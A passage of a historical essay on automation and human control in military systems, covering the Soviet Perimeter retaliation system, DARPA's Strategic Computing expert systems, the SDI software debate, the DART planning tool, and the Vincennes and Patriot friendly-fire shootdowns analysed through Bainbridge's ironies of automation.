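The Soviet system concentrated the power to launch in very few hands, so an attack that killed the leaders and destroyed the main command post might have prevented any reply. Perimeter was a reserve channel for this case. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* sets out the conditions for retaliating without the leader, and Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's description of the crew:

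1. In a crisis, the leader authorises retaliation in advance. Hoffman calls this the "permission sanction". Duty officers go to their posts in hardened concrete globes deep underground.
2. Equipment checks whether the command system can still reach the leader.
3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, by the shaking of the ground and other effects.
4. If the officers have the sanction, contact is lost and the sensors have detected explosions, the officers can launch the command rockets.
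5. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and its codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can launch on this signal without any action by their own crews. Bombers and submarines probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations.

An earthquake during a telephone failure would meet the second and third conditions, but in peacetime the lack of a sanction would still block a launch. In a crisis, once the sanction has been given, a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, even an accidental one, might trigger the sensors and cut the links at the same moment. The two tests are therefore not fully independent. The remaining safeguard would be the judgement of the officers in the globe, who would be unable to contact anyone to find out what had happened.

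This system kept a human in the loop, though a junior one. Engineers also considered a version without the officers. The leader would switch it on at the first signs of attack, and it would launch the command rockets automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set time. That is closer to having a human on the loop, although the people who could veto the launch might be dead. According to the chapter, the planners rejected this version because they might be unable to stop it.

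Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether the military had deployed an automatic trigger for retaliation. They were interviewed for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) later published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had explored automatic triggers, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and halted the work. Several others said that the military had deployed the automatic trigger but would switch it on only in a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, was among those who described the system's sensors, which, according to a summary by Rijmenants (2010), could work only after leaders had unblocked the system.

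The analyst Bruce Blair also concluded that the automatic trigger had become operational. When he first publicised the system in the early 1990s, The Independent reported fears that nobody in Russia could reverse a sensor error. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since even in the manned version machines test for the attack and silo missiles launch without their crews. But Danilevich and his colleagues contradict each other on whether the trigger was ever in service. The 2001 chapter agrees with Danilevich but notes that it relies on a few published reports, mainly by Blair and the retired Soviet officer Valery Yarynich.

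### Whether a guaranteed reply buys time

The best argument for Perimeter, as for the American airborne command posts, is that a leader who is sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. He can give the system advance authorization, do nothing more, and withdraw it if no warheads arrive. The designers of the automatic version similarly wanted retaliation to be certain, but possible to cancel if the warning proved false. The manned version serves the same purpose with less risk because the leader's silence alone cannot trigger a launch.

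The time would have been valuable because a submarine missile could reach Moscow in 17 to 22 minutes, by Podvig's estimate. Oko was not designed to detect such a launch, so the leader would have had only radar warning. Perimeter removed the fear of being unable to retaliate at all, but it relieved only part of the pressure to launch early, because it could pass an order only to weapons that had survived. A leader who expected to lose most of his silo missiles still had a reason to launch them on warning, and launch on warning remained a main option in Soviet doctrine.

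A secret system cannot deter an adversary who does not know it exists. The Soviet Union tested Perimeter in November 1984, according to Smith's *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, but did not announce it. UPI's *U.S. unaware of Soviet 'doomsday machine'* (2009) reports that Washington did not know of it. (Washington cannot have remained unaware for long after the Cold War, because the Pentagon's own contractor was recording testimony about Perimeter by 1992.) An American planner who had never heard of Perimeter might have thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, which is the belief the system should have discouraged. Secrecy does not weaken the argument that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more willing to wait, because only they had to know about it.

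### What is known of Russian practice

The 2001 chapter describes Perimeter as a reserve channel that a person must activate, from either the central command post or a reserve one. General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, has since said in an interview that Russia has modernised it (translated in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized*). The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes a Russian command centre that manages nuclear weapons on the decision of the top political and military leadership. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin wanted further upgrades to nuclear command and control, and mentioned press accounts that describe Perimeter as launching automatically.

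These accounts do not establish whether an automatic mode exists today, who can give the advance sanction, how long that sanction lasts, or what the crew would see before deciding. Modernisation could mean new radios in the command rockets, or software that takes over some of the crew's work.

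## Expert systems for commanders and the Strategic Computing programme, 1983–1994

In October 1983, a month after Petrov dismissed the false alarm from Oko, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA (formerly ARPA) published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for computers that could cope with situations their programmers had not foreseen. The plan estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

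DARPA's main example of the problem was a radar that had failed in a recent war. Its designers had meant it to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre and not be confused by decoys. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent aircraft over the horizon in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the spreading group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but programmers at home needed several days to write it, test it and fly it out. DARPA believed that expert systems would make such repairs much faster.

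### How an expert system reasons

An expert system is a program that draws conclusions by applying if-then rules collected from human specialists. It uses a simple method and a great deal of knowledge about one subject, whereas the symbol-manipulating programs of the 1950s combined a general method with very little knowledge. The program checks each rule against the facts it holds. When all of a rule's conditions are true, it adds the rule's conclusion to those facts, which engineers call "firing" the rule. The new fact may then satisfy the remaining conditions of another rule.

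Four rules are enough to classify an aircraft approaching a carrier:

| Rule | If the aircraft... | Then it is... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sends no coded reply and matches no flight plan | unidentified |
| 2 | flies below 1,000 metres and faster than 200 metres per second | on an attack profile |
| 3 | is unidentified and on an attack profile | probably hostile |
| 4 | is probably hostile, within 50 km and closing | a target for a fighter |

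The radar picks up an aircraft 45 km away, flying at a height of 600 metres and closing at 230 metres per second. It sends no reply and matches no flight plan. Rules 1 and 2 fire on these facts, their conclusions make rule 3 fire, and rule 4 then recommends a fighter. If an officer asks why, the program can list the rules it used. DARPA considered this a great advantage over conventional software, whose workings were hidden from its users.

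Now suppose the aircraft is one of the carrier's own, returning with battle damage. It has lost electrical power, so it cannot reply to the coded query and the pilot cannot use the radio. The pilot is hurrying home below the clouds. The program receives the same facts, fires the same rules and recommends a fighter. It has applied every rule correctly, but no rule covers damage, so its output cannot include that explanation. Its list of reasons would be accurate but would still mislead the officer. A human specialist would probably remember that some aircraft were due back, even if nobody had thought to ask about damaged ones when collecting the rules.

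A programmer could add a fifth rule saying that if an aircraft sends no reply and a friendly one is overdue from that direction, it may be a damaged friend. But rules 3 and 5 would contradict each other, so the program would need another rule to choose between them. An enemy who learned of the exception could also follow a returning aircraft home. The work of checking for conflicts grows quickly as rules are added. A system with 20,000 rules, the number DARPA expected naval battle management to need, has about 200 million pairs of rules that might conflict.

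Engineers call this weakness brittleness. An expert system can do well on the cases its rules cover and fail abruptly just outside them, with no sign that it has reached its limits. Such a system could have helped with the radar, since someone in the field might have entered a new rule within hours. But the first attack would still have succeeded, because nobody had anticipated the tactic.

### The three demonstrations

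DARPA chose three military applications to drive the research. The Autonomous Land Vehicle would test perception, the Pilot's Associate would advise in the cockpit, and a naval system would help an admiral command a carrier battle group. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA set many of the programme's technical targets to suit these applications.

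DARPA planned to spend $295 million on the Strategic Computing programme in the fiscal years 1984 to 1986, but assigned only $48 million of it to applications. Most of the rest was for research on chips, computers, vision, speech and reasoning. DARPA spent more than $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks.

The plan called for much larger and faster expert systems than anyone had built:

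| System | Number of rules | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical expert system in 1983 | 2,000 | 50–100 rules a second |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | 6,500 | 7,000 rules a second |
| Pilot's Associate | Several thousand for basic flight systems alone | About 100 times existing speeds |
| Naval battle management | 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second |

Firing one rule could take tens of thousands of instructions. The vehicle's navigation rules alone therefore required at least 70 million instructions a second, about twice what the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could execute.

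DARPA wanted the Autonomous Land Vehicle to be a robot scout that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h, find targets and report them. An expert system would plan the route from a digital map, and a vision system would find roads, obstacles and landmarks. Vision was the harder part. One university robot needed 15 minutes of calculation for every metre it moved along a corridor. To travel outdoors at 60 km/h, the vehicle would have to do the same work in 0.06 seconds, which is 15,000 times faster. DARPA also noted that existing programs recognised objects only in very specific settings, and that shadows, unusual angles and partly hidden objects remained a problem.

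The contractor, Martin Marietta, first showed the vehicle following a road in May 1985. The vehicle covered about a kilometre at roughly 3 km/h. *The Autonomous land vehicle (ALV) preliminary road-following demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes its separate vision, navigator and pilot subsystems. The vehicle later reached about 20 km/h on roads, but a cross-country run in 1987 covered only some 600 metres at about 3 km/h. DARPA ended the project around the end of the decade, before the vehicle had come close to completing the 50 km mission.

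Fighter pilots had more data and switches than they could handle in combat. DARPA proposed the **Pilot's Associate**, a group of linked expert systems that would monitor the aircraft's condition, follow the mission plan, assess threats and suggest tactics. Pilots would talk to it, in noise of up to 115 decibels, and train it to suit their preferences. It would also be able to act alone on matters the pilot had arranged beforehand, for example by adjusting the controls if a wing was damaged.

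DARPA intended to compare pilots' combat performance with and without the associate on instrumented ranges. Teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas tested the system in simulators, but it never flew in a fighter, so the comparison did not take place. Simulator tests can show that pilots find advice useful in situations the designers have prepared. They are a poor test of brittleness, because designers who overlook a situation when writing the rules may also leave it out of the simulator. The Army later adapted the idea for helicopters.

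**Naval battle management.** The third system would display the whole battle area, rank guesses about the enemy's intentions and generate possible responses. It would then simulate each one and explain the likely outcome to the commander. Once the commander chose one, the system would write and distribute the operation plan, then compare events with the simulation. It was still a decision support system, but the software would do nearly all the work on which the commander's decision depended.

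A weakness of this design was that the program would use the same knowledge of the enemy to propose options and to predict their outcomes. If the enemy invented a tactic like the splitting formation, the program could overrate or underrate every option, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

DARPA built on earlier trials aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* and worked with the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii. Staff there used an expert system to track which ships were ready and to find a replacement when one broke down. This was useful, but a much narrower task than estimating an enemy's intentions. The complete adviser that DARPA had described in 1983 did not enter service.

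The timetable was part of the trouble. *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program* (2012), the SNU Biointelligence Lab's lecture notes on Nils Nilsson's history of artificial intelligence, explains that the applications depended on inventions nobody had yet made, and that a tight schedule of demonstrations is a bad setting for invention. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped supporting, has a section titled "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". Most of the veterans Roland and Shiman met believed the programme had made a historic contribution to computing, but disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements. The programme's gains in computing and in separate skills such as speech recognition are easier to defend than its three military systems.

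### Software for a war nobody could rehearse

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was far larger than Strategic Computing. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1986) defended a request for $4.8 billion for one year. Satellites and ground stations would have to detect thousands of objects, separate warheads from decoys and assign weapons to the warheads within about half an hour. In its 1983 plan, DARPA already expected such a defence to rely almost completely on automation.

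The SDI organisation appointed a panel in 1985 to study the computing problem. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned on 28 June. Parnas had long experience of military software and did not object to weapons work in general. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave technical reasons why nobody could trust the program:

- Its authors would not know what the enemy's warheads and decoys looked like until the battle.
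- An attack could destroy sensors, computers and links, in combinations that nobody could predict.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions.
- The war would be too short for people to intervene much, or for programmers to correct mistakes.
- The program would have to meet strict deadlines without a known limit on its workload.
- It would connect many other large programs, which different teams would keep changing.

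The lack of testing mattered so much because software can work in two cases and fail in one that lies between them. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will also hold 15, because small changes in load have small effects, but a program that works with 10 targets and with 20 may fail with 15 if that number leads to a branch that nobody has tried. Programmers make software reliable mainly by using it, finding its errors and correcting them. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried military computers in Vietnam.

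Parnas did not expect expert systems to help. Their developers typically added a rule whenever they met a case that the existing rules did not handle, and he thought this produced programs whose failures nobody could predict. He also pointed out that there might be no experts to interview, since nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

The remaining members replied in December with the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). They concluded that the software was feasible, but only if the whole defence was designed to keep it simple. They criticised contractors for choosing sensors and weapons first and planning to add the software afterwards. The contractors' designs also relied on closely coordinating the entire defence, which would need very complicated programs that nobody could test properly.

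The panel preferred small battle groups of a few satellites, each able to fight independently. Without central coordination, two groups might shoot at the same missile. Preliminary simulations of attacks on missiles during launch suggested that this would waste relatively few shots. A defence would need about 1,200 shots, compared with 1,000 under perfect coordination. In exchange, an error in one group would not spread to the others, and engineers could test a group separately and infer how the whole defence would perform. The panel noted that planners already judged the American missile force this way. If a type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they assumed that about 80% of those missiles would do so in a war.

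This inference works only if the failures are independent. If 100 battle groups each have a 10% chance of failing independently, about ten will fail, and the chance of losing 30 or more is less than one in a million. But if all the groups use the same program to recognise warheads, there may be a 10% chance that the enemy has a decoy that fools it. Each group would still have a 10% chance of failing, but there would be a 10% chance of losing all 100 at once. Tests of single groups would not distinguish these cases.

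The panel partly anticipated this objection by recommending that different suppliers write different software. It also advised research into whether separate programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Using different suppliers would reduce the danger from a programming error, but they might all rely on the same intelligence about Soviet decoys. The panel also wanted to keep some central coordination, to stop too many warheads reaching one area, and admitted that this coordination would be hard to test except by simulation.

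Parnas and the panel agreed that such large software would always contain errors, that only a war could test the full system, and that artificial intelligence would not be enough. Much of their disagreement was about how good the defence had to be. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that an untrustworthy defence would not allow the country to give up nuclear deterrence. The panel thought that even an imperfect early system could be useful by making a Soviet attacker less certain of success. A defence that stopped 90% of 10,000 warheads would still let 1,000 through. It might discourage a planned attack on missile silos, but it would not protect cities. The panel also found that the military had not yet defined what the system must achieve, the same omission that had made SAGE so hard to judge.

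The United States never built the full system, so no war or exercise settled the matter. The panel's advice to simplify the whole design instead of hoping for better programmers still holds, as does its case for containing errors locally. One of Parnas's supporting points is out of date. In 1985, mathematical proofs of correctness covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, and programmers have since proved much larger ones correct. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and Parnas had already observed that nobody could write a reliable specification for an unknown enemy. His objections about unfamiliar decoys and the lack of a realistic test still apply to any defence that must work the first time against a large attack.

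Human control did not remove these difficulties. The panel suggested that leaders could authorise only some battle groups to fire. This would let them choose the scale of the response, but it would not give anyone time to check whether each target was a warhead.

### DART and the Gulf deployment

Air Force officers expected quick results from the new technology. In June 1985 Colonel Carl O'Berry, commander of the service's research centre at Rome, New York, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Harvest and Seedtime in C3I*) that the next few years would bring "absolutely amazing" demonstrations of battle management. The Rome laboratory's best-known success was instead in transport planning.

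A military exercise in 1989 exposed bottlenecks in the systems that supported American forces. In July 1990, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, the companies BBN and ISX worked with the laboratory to show officers an early version of a planning program called DART. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August. After a formal proposal in November, the developers produced a working prototype in eight weeks. They delivered it to US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world, as the air war began in January 1991.

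A deployment plan lists thousands of units and loads, with their origins, destinations and required dates. DART let planners change this list on a screen and test whether the available ships and aircraft could deliver everything on time. For example, a hypothetical plan might require 60,000 tonnes of equipment ashore by day 20. If the voyage takes 12 days and the port can unload 5,000 tonnes a day, unloading takes another 12 days and ends on day 24, four days late. The program would show this delay, and the planner could add a second port, send less equipment or accept the delay, then run the test again.

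A US Department of Commerce report claimed that DART's use in the Gulf deployment had repaid everything the government had spent on artificial intelligence and knowledge-based systems over 30 years. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* still cites work that describes DART as a success. The claim calls for caution because American forces had been moving to the Gulf since August, so a prototype that arrived in January could not have improved the first five months. It could still have saved a great deal on later movements, but any figure for the savings depends on an estimate of what planners would have done without it.

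The case for DART as a useful tool does not depend on that figure. Its problem was large but well defined, because staff could look up distances, cargo weights and ship capacities. Iraq could disrupt the plan, but it was not constantly trying to deceive the program. Most importantly, planners had hours or days to examine the answer. If the program had the wrong unloading rate, someone could telephone the port and correct it before a ship sailed. The officer with 12 seconds to veto a missile launch cannot check the information with a second source in this way.

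The developers also followed Earnest's recommendation, which he had drawn from his experience with the large command systems of the 1960s, by giving users a small working version of DART first and then improving it. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack completed the formal account of what the system did, *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992), in December 1992, almost two years after planners had begun to use it.

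## Supervised air-defence weapons: the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, 1988–2005

The crews of two American air-defence weapons, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, had a few minutes at most to question the computer's answers, while planners using DART had hours. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew misread computer data that were largely correct, whereas the Patriot crews trusted computer output that was wrong.

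### What each system lets people stop

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on its author's long experience as an Army engineering psychologist, describes Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. In both modes, the radar detects an object and the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (level 5 on the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues), while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6). In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

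Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where it is more likely to misidentify a target. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all or nothing, giving operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for anything else, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley says the Army trusted the mode too much after the war, then reduced the training and experience of the crews.

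Published descriptions of Aegis also list modes ranging from semi-automatic, in which people choose the targets, to automatic, for a ship under heavy attack. On the Vincennes, people controlled each missile launch. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, one officer had to assign the target and select a weapon, a supervisor had to authorise firing, and the captain had to turn a key. The ship's short-range gun was in automatic mode, but with "hold fire" switched on.

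The crew could also give the computer if-then rules, much like those of an expert system. One rule labelled an unidentified object as an assumed enemy if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. The airliner was far too low and slow to trigger this rule, but a sailor labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" by hand because standing instructions required that label for every track from Iran.

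Four large screens showed the captain and his senior officers the position and course of each track, and any label an operator had typed. The screens could not show altitude, so an operator had to select the track on a console and read its altitude from a small display. When someone decided that the airliner was a fighter, a large screen showed the label "F-14" but not the aircraft's altitude, which the radar was measuring correctly.

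### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. At the time, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks. American commanders had warned their ships that F-14 fighters had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and that an attack was possible over the weekend of 4 July.

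The table gives Iranian local time and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft at 47 miles and 900 feet, sending a civilian code | Label it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Begin radio warnings, which get no answer |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Report a military code and a possible F-14 |
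| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tell the Gulf commander they will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | Begin reporting that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
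| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

Captain Will Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire, and he had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. When the aircraft was still nearly 30 miles away, one officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

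The launch controls delayed the crew. The missile supervisor pressed one button more than 20 times to no effect, because the officer who had to select a weapon kept pressing the wrong key. The launch procedure required several people to agree to fire, but no step tested whether the target was an enemy.

### Where the F-14 came from

Aircraft answer coded radio queries in several modes. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode 3, but airliners do not use Mode 2. Flight 655 replied in Mode 3 throughout, and Aegis recorded no other replies from it. But the crew member responsible for identification reported a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

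Fogarty's team traced this to a separate query device. It accepted replies only from a chosen distance, which the operator had to change by hand. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, then did not change the distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The device displayed the code without linking it to a track, and the operator wrongly assigned it to the airliner.

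The same operator also checked an airline schedule when the track appeared, but the flight was late. The large screen showed the air route as a single line, although the real corridor was 20 miles wide. Rogers counted the aircraft's position, three or four miles off the centre, against it.

### How a climbing aircraft came to be descending

The altitude error is harder to explain. The tactical information coordinator, whose job was to keep the air picture up to date, reported at every break on the command circuit that the aircraft was descending, and was eventually shouting. The senior air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed this on without checking his own console, which would have shown the altitude rising. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

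Three other crew members supported the coordinator, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached the conclusion independently. If they had heard it on the circuit, their agreement added no evidence.

Fogarty suggested, among other explanations, that the coordinator may have read out the falling distance ("eleven, ten, nine"), which others took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on the display. The source of the 7,800-foot altitude that several crew members remembered is clearer. The aircraft did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

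The inquiry also asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist how combat stress might have affected the crew. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people become convinced they know what is happening and unconsciously distort contrary information to fit. Once convinced that an F-14 was attacking, the coordinator would have expected it to descend rather than climb. Fatigue, noise and the gunfight would have made the error more likely.

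The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers a rough comparison. Its crew tracked the same aircraft and read an altitude of about 11,000 feet and a civilian code. Some of the crew identified it as an airliner, and the captain judged it no threat. But the Sides wasn't fighting gunboats, and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it, so the comparison supports expectation and stress as a joint explanation for the Vincennes crew's error but can't separate their effects.

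### What the inquiry left unsettled

The psychological explanation is plausible but hard to test. The medical team arrived after the formal hearings had closed. The inquiry does not list the command circuit among those recorded, so evidence of what people told Rogers, and when, comes largely from their memories. Investigators could reconstruct which buttons the console operators had pressed, but not what Rogers and the two officers beside him had done.

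The crew may also have mistaken another aircraft's data for the airliner's. Fogarty's timeline leaves this possibility open, but he does not pursue it in his opinions. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then changed to 4131, the number the Sides had given it. A British ship soon used 4474 for a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away. Anyone who then entered 4474 would have got that aircraft's data, and the recordings show that someone on the Vincennes selected that track for five seconds at 10:22. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up in the data link, but someone could still have entered the wrong number. The similar speeds are only suggestive, and the report does not record whether the other aircraft was descending.

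Reviewers of the report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who had appointed Fogarty, thought the last report of a descent might have been "pivotal" to the decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive. Crowe had himself given the first public account, which said that the aircraft was diving, outside its normal air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles per hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared this account with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three claims.

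Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. Fogarty found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during that fight, but he gave this a single line and did not discuss it in his opinions on responsibility. Crowe also called the airliner's failure to answer the warnings negligent. Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

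The inquiry found no culpable conduct, but it faulted an officer for inadequately verifying what he told Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified him as Commander Lustig. Crist had also censured someone whose name does not appear in the released papers. Another copy of the file, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), contains an order for Crist to withdraw the censure.

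Aegis was found to have "functioned as designed". *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, makes the broader criticism that investigators who clear software on these grounds overlook the design. Software can meet every requirement and still present information so badly that its users are likely to fail. Fogarty's own recommendations support this, because they included changes to equipment that had worked as designed. He wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens, and to find a way of making the query device follow the selected aircraft.

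### A Tornado classified as a missile

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight towards them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists the causes that the British inquiry found:

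- The computer's criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted query (Mode 4). Its equipment had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that every coalition aircraft used.
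- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
- Trainers had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general threats, but not the specific threats from Iraq or false alarms.

The query was a weak check because the computer had already used the missing reply as evidence in classifying the track as a missile. When the crew took the same silence as confirmation, they counted that evidence twice. An independent check would have come from another radar or from someone who knew which aircraft were returning to Kuwait, but the battery could not easily get one.

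The inquiry thought that Mode 1 codes would have made the accident less likely. But if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power, it might not have replied in that mode either. Waiting to fire would probably have helped more, since the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known that, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

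### An order to get ready

Commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. According to Hawley, the missile then switched on its own seeker near the predicted target and detected the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

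The standby rule gave people an extra veto, but it made preparing to fire and agreeing to fire the same action, so nobody could prepare and then check again before firing. The director either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair. The evidence looked clear to investigators who already knew that the track was false, but the crews had done what the Army taught them.

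### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and certainly stopped eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions during those 30 days of fighting, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

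As with the missile-warning alarms, the rarity of real attacks mattered as much as the error rate. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,500 flights, but these made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and everything else had stayed the same, two errors would have been 0.2% of engagements. The Army had prepared its crews for something closer to this larger attack. The Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and its operators as trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

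The Board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly. The problem was already known from training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Batteries could be "very much alone" because the links for sharing and matching tracks with other radars were inadequate or missing. Pilots also had trouble with identification. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the battery's radar.

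### Bainbridge's ironies

Twenty years before the Patriot shootdowns, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the difficulty of supervising automatic equipment. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Licklider had made a similar complaint in 1960. Bainbridge added several reasons why the remaining job may be harder than the old one:

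- Skills fade without use. A machine usually needs help when something unusual has happened, so the person who takes over needs more skill than normal but has had less practice.
- People cannot watch for rare events for long. Even a motivated observer stops watching effectively after about half an hour in which very little happens.
- Someone who has not been controlling the process lacks an up-to-date picture of it and needs time to build one. Operators of manual plants often arrived 15 to 30 minutes early for this reason.
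- If a computer decides faster than people and weighs more information, people cannot check each decision as it is made. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task".
- The most reliable automatic systems may need the most training, because their operators rarely get real practice.

The Patriot cases fit the fourth irony best. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not work through the computer's classification in a minute and had little outside information to judge it against. The cases also show automation bias, but the crews' training had encouraged it. Bainbridge's point about practice also applies, because the crews had not learned to recognise false alarms. Hawley writes that, with a poorly trained crew, such a weapon is "a de facto fully automated system" whatever its formal controls.

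Lapses in vigilance explain less about the shootdowns. Afterwards, an Army general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks this demand is unreasonable because people are poor at sustained monitoring and slow to work out again what is happening. But the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had noticed the track in time. A more alert crew with the same training, broken links and symbol on the screen might well have fired too.

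The operators on the Vincennes were overloaded rather than bored, but they still went wrong on the task that automation had left to them. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately, but the crew had to decide what it was. Rogers also had to work out the air threat quickly while his attention was elsewhere, which fits the third irony. His crew had trained intensively, but in one large exercise on the way to the Gulf they had told friend from foe mainly by encrypted replies, which airliners do not send.

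Bainbridge's argument covers only part of what happened on the Vincennes. She wrote about people who must judge an automatic controller, whereas Captain Rogers mainly had to judge other people's reports. His crew had to read one number correctly from the computer and make sure it reached him, but they did not have to outthink the computer.

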